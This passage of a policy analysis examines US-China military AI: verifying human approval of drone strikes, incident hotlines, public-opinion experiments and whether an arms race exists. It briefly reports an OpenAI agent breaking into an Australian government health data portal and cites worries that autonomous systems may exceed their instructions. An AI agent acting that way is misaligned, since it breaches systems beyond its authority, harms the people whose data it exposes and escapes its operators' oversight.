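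An inspector would not need to check every drone if their software didn't change. If 50 of 1,000 drones lacked the approval step, examining 60 at random would give her about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50. For missiles or tanks, such a result would remain useful for months, but a software update to the drones could make it out of date by evening.

An inspection would also be a serious risk for the host, because someone who reads the code a drone uses to find tanks can work out how to hide tanks from it. Neither military seems likely to accept that for a weapon it values.

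One way to make human approval easier to verify is to build it into the hardware, much as Soviet missiles needed a preliminary command before they could launch. Engineers could build a drone whose warhead stays inert until it receives a single-use code from a control station. The owner could not remove this lock with a radio update and would have to open each drone, which tamper-evident seals would reveal. An inspector could check the lock without reading the targeting software, but would still have to check that a person issues the codes.

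Such a lock would be a fairly costly signal, because the drone would be useless whenever the enemy jammed its link, and attacking through jamming is a main reason for wanting autonomy. A state planning to cheat would give up an advantage on every locked drone. But it could also keep unlocked drones elsewhere, as the Soviet Union hid germ laboratories among civilian ones, so the strength of the signal would depend on how hard they were to hide. Jervis's advice to begin with the weapons that offer a cheat the least gain would suggest starting with a small class of short-range drones.

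A less intrusive idea is for governments to keep tamper-evident records of who approved each strike and offer them after a disputed attack, so that nobody would have to let foreigners inspect a working weapon beforehand. However, the accused government would supply the records, and they would help most when it was innocent and willing to give up some secrets to prove it.

### Confidence-building measures

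Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they do not slow either side's AI work or change the balance of power, and no one enforces or verifies them. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to grow into a war. Officials can take these steps without trusting each other much or settling whose ethics are better.

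By that standard, the governments can gain something from their September agreement even if it never reduces the number of drones. But confidence-building measures do little to ease the three fears. A planner who expects China to skip testing will still expect that after the phone line opens, though the line might make him less likely to mistake a software failure for an attack.

Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance, and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful precedent. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing one another at close range, and sometimes colliding. The agreement set rules for how ships should manoeuvre near each other, what signals they should give and which provocations, such as simulated attacks, crews should avoid, but it did not limit the size of either navy. The two navies met every year to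 review incidents.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement regulated conduct that the other side could see. A Soviet captain knew at once if an American ship had aimed its guns at him, and he could raise it at the next meeting. A captain cannot see whether a human controls a drone, so the agreement would be a precedent for rules on how drones behave near other countries' forces, but not for promises about approval steps. Governments could agree, for example, that armed drones will keep a minimum distance from crewed ships or signal that nobody is aboard. A captain could see a breach of either rule without knowing anything about the software.

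The two militaries already hold meetings where they could discuss military AI. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the Shenzhen summit, and reviewed how well each had followed their joint rules for air and sea encounters during the year, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* reports that another group met in Washington earlier that month to discuss crisis communication and how to avoid miscalculation. The Chinese defence ministry's summaries of the two meetings do not mention AI. Adding drones to the yearly review would require less diplomacy than a new treaty, and officers who operate near each other would negotiate the details.

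### What the expert dialogue proposed

American and Chinese specialists have worked on more ambitious rules since 2019, in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution runs with Tsinghua University. Two of the specialists, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, published proposals in September 2026. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. She notes that a system acting alone could malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under a third party's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell. Jiang proposed similar red lines that would protect energy, finance and healthcare and ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons.

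If both sides kept Sisson's rule, there would be fewer accidental attacks. But a government that believed its rival kept the rule would conclude that humans had ordered any attack it suffered, so the remaining accidents might look more deliberate than they do now.

That strengthens the case for Jiang's other proposal, a military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use it to report that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating, before the other side retaliated. The precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. According to 陈, a senior OpenAI executive said that his company had discussed something similar for AI.

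Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that hotlines work well with Beijing because, she says, Chinese officials will not talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. That case is an imperfect guide because the Americans were calling to complain. In an AI accident, the government at fault would usually have the stronger reason to call, though its officials might still wait for permission. Jiang himself worries about exchanges between automated defences that escalate too fast for people to intervene. A hotline would help more in a slower crisis such as the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, when there were hours to correct a mistake.

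Bessent wants the United States and China to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their models. This would also require companies to detect the incidents and tell their governments. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal. The company discovered this only in August and told the Australians in September.

Honest warnings, like promises, are hard to believe, because an attacker would also call and claim it was an accident. The caller would be more believable if he shut the system down while the other side watched the attack stop, or gave the victim technical details that helped repair the damage. An attacker would lose the benefit of his attack by doing either, so both would be costly signals, small enough for officials to send in an afternoon.

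Jiang's most useful proposal may be that the two countries agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen understanding show why a shared definition is needed. Negotiators would have to decide whether a person must approve each target, each flight or only the start of a campaign, how long that person must have to decide, and whether they must be able to call the weapon back. Each answer would rule out something that one of the militaries might want, so it would reveal more about that military's plans than another general statement in favour of human control.

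A definition would still depend on later leaders, an obstacle that Patell and Guest stress. The record since Lima is mildly encouraging on this point, because Biden and a Trump cabinet member have both reported an understanding with Xi about human control, although they disagree about much else. A signal can also be useful without removing all doubt. Two governments that already lean towards restraint might gain from an imperfect definition, a few locked drones and a yearly meeting of officers, but a government set on rushing could agree to the meeting and ignore the rest.

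## Is suspicion the cause? Experiments, spending and other explanations

In March 2026, Jiang Bin warned that American military AI could make *The Terminator* come true. Robert Work had already used the same image for America's competitors. While he was deputy secretary of defense, he asked how the United States should respond if they "go to Terminators" that decide faster than people do, even if they decide badly. His question is almost entirely about the fear of being outpaced by a less careful rival, and Scharre (2021) quotes it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* as a classic security dilemma.

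The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner noticed a similar symmetry when he talked to people in the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They described the American government much as Americans described the Soviet one, and he called this a mirror image. Two such views can match without both being wrong, since one government may be more ruthless than the other. The views may also have no effect on policy. Officials who think the worst of a rival may hurry a drone into service for other reasons, such as a battlefield report, a budget deadline or a persuasive supplier.

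### When another country builds first

In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the United States should develop AI-enabled weapons for use in conflicts with other countries. Forty-eight percent opposed it and 39 percent supported it. When Gallup asked about a case in which other nations developed the weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent, according to Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that strong support roughly doubled, to 25 percent. Its headline names China, but Vigers and Lall describe a question about other nations in general.

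An experiment on 2,500 Americans, *AI on the Battlefield?*, points the same way. Respondents who learned that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons supported these weapons more, whether those countries were rivals or allies. Suspicion doesn't easily explain the result for allies, because Americans have no reason to fear a friendly country's ruthlessness. They may think that a weapon their allies are building can't be so immoral, or that their own country should not be left behind.

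News of foreign competition did not change respondents' support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People who want to match a rival but would also accept a mutual limit are behaving like players in an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma.

These questions, like Truman's about the hydrogen bomb, concern whether another country has the weapon, not how it would use it. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, came closer to testing whether the enemy's character matters. In an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, they varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and this had no significant effect on support for using autonomous weapons. Respondents in China were the most supportive overall. Because both opponents were hostile, the experiment could not show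 how a scrupulous opponent would affect support.

A better experiment would hold the rival's weapon constant and change only the rules for testing and using it. Everyone would read about the same Chinese drone. A random half would read that Chinese officers test it for a year and approve each strike, and the other half would read that they do neither. Everyone would then say how long the United States should test its own drone before fielding it. If the two groups' answers differed, suspicion of the rival's ethics would have caused the difference, at least among the participants.

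### Which arguments move people

The dispute over how to measure such opinions began a decade earlier. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, had found in a 2013 survey that a majority of Americans, including a majority of military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, then ran an experiment to test how firm that opposition was. Among respondents who heard no arguments, 48 percent were opposed and 38 percent in favour. Gallup's figures in 2025 were almost identical, so baseline opinion seems to have changed very little despite ten years of progress in AI, although Horowitz had used a convenience sample and the questions differed.

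Support rose when Horowitz told some of his respondents that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, reports that in a 2015 American online experiment with these framings, support was 61 percent when the weapons protected soldiers and worked better than existing ones, and 41 percent when they were offensive and no better. This 20-point gap is larger than the 14-point rise in support that the Gallup poll found if other nations built the weapons first. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but a weapon's usefulness appears to increase support at least as much as the prospect of a rival building one.

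Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that Horowitz had tested only arguments in favour of autonomous weapons and had not asked anyone to imagine robots that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. She also thought he had measured the wrong thing, because people who set aside a moral objection when told that their soldiers' lives depend on the weapons still hold that objection. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that most people know little about such weapons and form their views by hearing leaders argue, so an experiment should include those arguments.

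Carpenter's objection is a serious one if the question is what the public conscience demands. Horowitz's method is better suited to testing whether people will abandon ethical limits under pressure, because a government that wants to hurry will make the same arguments. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in Colgate University's student newspaper, the Colgate Maroon-News, quotes Horowitz as saying that moral qualms go away when adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. But the public will also hear from critics of a hasty programme, who will talk about malfunctions.

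People also distinguish between having a weapon and deploying it. A poll by ITIF (2026), a Washington research group on technology policy, found that 21 percent of Americans would develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49 percent would research them without deploying them, and 13 percent opposed even research. Seventy-one percent agreed that the country should study the weapons to defend itself against enemies who might use them. When Gallup asked about AI in general, 80 percent wanted the government to keep its rules on safety and data security even if development slowed, and only 9 percent preferred the greatest possible speed (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

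A rival's weapon therefore makes many Americans want their country to have one too, but none of these polls shows that it makes them want one before testing is finished.

### Seeing it from the other side

Fear of the rival has at least proved hard to reduce in both countries. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports matching experiments on the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and mid-2023. Participants were prompted to consider four things that scholars expect to calm a security dilemma: offensive weapons can be told from defensive ones, the two economies depend on each other, both countries have nuclear weapons, and each side's fear feeds the other's. The prompts did not easily reduce people's sense of threat. Jervis thought that the ability to tell offensive from defensive weapons should matter a great deal to states, and he may still be right,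 since the experiments tested how the public responds to a sentence in a questionnaire.

The spiral model's most obvious remedy is to ask people to imagine the rival's point of view. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tried this with American and Chinese participants. According to Landau-Wells's summary in *Effort versus accuracy* (2024), the exercise made some participants more willing to escalate and others less, depending on what they already believed about the adversary. This makes sense, because someone convinced that Beijing is predatory will imagine predatory plans when trying hard to think like Beijing.

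Landau-Wells tested whether people who try to understand others' fears do so accurately. She divided 839 Americans into two groups. One group rated nine kinds of possible harm to explain why they themselves found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and the other guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Guessers who thought the issue about as dangerous as the worried group did were more accurate than chance. The guesses of those who did not were less likely than random guesses to fall within the range of real answers. Thinking first about the worried group's emotions did not significantly improve accuracy.

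If the same holds between governments, an American officer who sees nothing alarming in American targeting software will probably guess wrong about why it alarms a Chinese officer, even if he tries sincerely. His guess may also be harder to correct, because he will think he has already considered the other side's view. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns of risks in relying on empathy to correct misperception. But Landau-Wells studied domestic issues and ordinary citizens, and an officer whose career depends on understanding China may do better.

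### From citizens to officials

The largest recent survey suggests that the rival country is only part of what people consider when they judge military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from searching satellite images for supply routes to finding and destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last was the least popular in every country. The best predictor of support across the six uses was a belief that AI benefits society, for instance by expanding the economy, followed by willingness to use military force.

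Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as dangerous to be less supportive, but found them more supportive. They suggest that some respondents see the danger as a reason to need the weapons, which would be the public's version of the fear of being outpaced. The survey cannot confirm this, since a correlation does not show what respondents were thinking. The geopolitical patterns the researchers highlight involve distrust of Russia among Europeans and trust in the United States among Americans and the British, but not distrust of China.

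Citizens do not decide when a drone enters service. Jungherr and colleagues note that they did not observe how policymakers respond to public attitudes, and the link is probably weaker in China, where voters cannot remove the leadership. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise their own military to a stranger. In both countries, officials have read intelligence that the public has not, and they will be blamed for an accident or a defeat. Public opinion can show which arguments could win a government public support, but not which ones persuaded the government itself.

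Surveys of officials are rarer and smaller. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent were serving or had served in the government. Seventy-two percent put misuse of AI by adversaries among their top three threats to the country, more than chose any other threat. Yet most did not share Hegseth's view that speed matters more than imperfect alignment. On speed of development versus safety, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI weapons, and 10 percent were against.

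The same professional community can evidently fear adversaries and still want caution. The sample has its own bias, since the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The survey also came months after Hegseth's strategy, and some respondents may have been reacting against it. But if their answers are roughly typical, the pressure for speed in 2026 came more from the Pentagon's leadership than from a general belief among officials that a ruthless rival left them no choice.

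### Whether there is an arms race

The phrase "arms race" implies a cause. Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes 20 or 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion, and concluded that there was no AI arms race by that definition.

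The figure is six years old and predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, but Wallace's test would probably give the same result today, because AI spending is too small a part of the military budget to change it. To raise a $700 billion budget by 10 percent on its own, AI spending would have had to jump from $5 billion to $75 billion in one year. The AI contracts that the Pentagon awarded to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025, which Axios puts at up to $200 million, would add very little to the total. Moving money from artillery to drones would add nothing. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that militaries have been moving money in this way, into autonomous systems, defences against drones and AI for command, since drones proved decisive in Ukraine.

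An exact total for current military AI spending would also depend on what one counts. Scharre points out that AI is more like electricity than a missile, so an accountant would have to decide how much of a destroyer's price to assign to its ship-recognition software.

Spending is a particularly poor guide to recklessness, because a military that cuts a year of trials saves money. Scharre thinks that no arms race exists but that belief in one could lead militaries to skimp on testing, and he prefers to call the situation a security dilemma. He also allows that "arms race" has a looser meaning in biology, where predators and prey keep evolving to outrun each other, and that this meaning fits a competition to make decisions faster.

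Officials who talk of a race can reasonably reply that the competition is real, as Scharre accepts, and that a public told there is no race may be unwilling to pay for defence. The Gallup figures give them some support, because a majority backed American AI weapons only when other countries had them first. Critics can use the same figures to argue that talk of a rival's lead is a way to win approval for a programme that officials already wanted. Neither argument shows that calling the competition a race has ever led to shorter testing.

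The other half of Wallace's definition matters more here. It requires the growth in spending to come from competition between the two militaries, not from domestic forces. Calling something an arms race on his definition therefore requires knowing why the two countries are spending, which cannot be determined from the size of their budgets.

### Other reasons to hurry

Militaries have fielded dangerous machines too early without pressure from a rival. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Testers planned 103 tests of a hazard called vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift, but ran only 33. In April 2000 the hazard caused a crash that killed 19 people. Government investigators blamed "schedule pressures"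 for the missing tests, and the programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the testing. A country's rush to field a weapon therefore does not by itself show that it was responding to a foreign threat.

The war in Ukraine is probably the strongest outside influence on how fast armies adopt autonomous drones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that combat there has closed the gap between building a prototype and showing that it works, which leaves every other military less time to plan. A forum post, *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a deputy prime minister of Ukraine, said his country strives for full autonomy. Ukraine has every reason to condemn Russia's conduct, but it would want drones that survive jamming even if the Russian army obeyed every rule.

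China can also learn from the war in Ukraine. According to a press investigation that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, Russia and China discussed trading Russian combat data from the war for Chinese AI. Chinese engineers would find such data useful whatever they thought of American ethics.

Buying drones quickly may also be less reckless if they have already been used in combat. Thousands of missions over Ukraine may provide better evidence than a test range could. But combat gives much more reliable evidence of whether a drone hits tanks than of how often it hits ambulances, and results from a land war are a weak guide to how it would perform at sea near Taiwan.

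The lesson of the war with Iran was more ambiguous. Jungherr and colleagues note that reports credited AI-supported targeting with letting American forces strike an unprecedented number of targets, while reports of civilian casualties raised doubts about the same software. An officer impressed by the number of targets would want more of the software without any thought of China. But the war can explain only decisions that came after it.

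**Commercial progress.** Companies release better models every few months for their own reasons, so a military that tests for a year ends up fielding last year's model. This makes caution harder to justify even if no rival exists. Commercial progress also narrows the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close contests were more dangerous, even when the runner-up was as scrupulous as the leader.

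Companies and armed services that want money have reason to overstate a rival's progress, as the missile gap suggested. Several of the specialists whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed complained that the government has too few experts of its own, so it depends on vendors to tell it what AI can do. One warned that companies could use this dependence to shape policy for profit. The services may also have a new reason to hurry. A service that expects to lose control of its drones to the new Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2027 might want to field them its own way before then, though there is no evidence yet that any service is doing so.

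The hope of advantage may also drive racing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents feared that foreign AI would erode America's technological superiority. A government with this fear wants to keep its lead, which is different from wanting to be safe, and it would have the same reason to hurry even if its competitor were scrupulous. Chinese officials make this point when they complain that Washington seeks absolute superiority.

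Leading may itself make a country feel less safe. *The Damocles Delusion* presents experiments in which Americans who thought their country's power was rising perceived more threat than those who thought it was declining. Similarly, a computer analysis of the State Department's published Cold War records found that American officials' sense of their own country's power was associated with a stronger sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If people react to power this way, an alarming American memorandum about Chinese AI may be as much evidence of American confidence as of what China is doing.

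### What would show that suspicion made the difference

These causes usually act together, so it is useful to ask of a particular decision whether the same officials would have tested for longer if they had thought the rival equally capable but more careful. Suppose an army plans to test a drone for twelve months but cuts the trial to nine because its funding expires in September. It then receives an intelligence report that the rival fields its drones untested, and cuts the trial to four. The budget explains three of the lost months, and suspicion of the rival's ethics explains the other five. Someone who knew only the final length would attribute the whole cut to whichever cause he already favoured.

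Each cause should leave different traces in the papers and in what happens afterwards.

| Cause of a shortened trial | What officials would discuss before the cut | What they would do if the cause went away |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of the rival's ethics | The rival's testing rules and who approves its strikes | Lengthen the trial on learning that the rival is careful |
| Fear of the rival's capability | The number, range and speed of its drones | Lengthen it if the rival's drones work badly, however careful the rival is |
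| Battlefield results | Which drones survived jamming in Ukraine | Lengthen it when tactics change and old results lose their value |
| Commercial progress | When the next model comes out | Lengthen it when new models stop being much better |
| Company or service interests | Contract dates and shares of the budget | Lengthen it once the money is secure |
| Hope of advantage | What the weapon would allow the state to do | Nothing, if the rival merely proves to be careful |

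When Lewis Strauss first urged an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb, his stated aim was to stay ahead. He made his remark to Truman about a government of atheists some seven weeks later. The remark may have been sincere, and it may even have been in his mind all along. But it is weaker evidence of his motive than it looks, because he wrote it after he had taken his position and needed to persuade someone else. The same caution applies to the claim about competitors' oversight in Trump's June memorandum.

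For American weapons, one promising source of evidence is the notice that Congress must receive when the department waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon. If the department justified the waiver by citing the rival's lack of human control, and relied on an intelligence assessment made before the decision, that would be good evidence that suspicion was a cause. If it cited only the rival's numbers, that would suggest fear of the rival's capability.

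Chinese decisions leave fewer public documents, but some are available. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of Chinese military procurement documents, which found a lasting interest in detecting American ships and satellites. A researcher could compare such documents from before and after Hegseth's January 2026 strategy to see whether they asked for less testing only on the kinds of weapon that the Americans were hurrying. A drop for all weapons would suggest another cause, such as the new fast lanes for civilian technology.

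The most convincing evidence that suspicion causes racing would be a government slowing down after learning that its rival was more careful than it had believed. If the intelligence work on foreign AI rules that Trump ordered in June showed that the Chinese army tested a certain drone thoroughly, and the Pentagon then restored tests it had cut from its own equivalent, it would be hard to doubt that suspicion had caused the cut. If the Pentagon learned this and changed nothing, suspicion might still have started the rush, but something else would be keeping it going.
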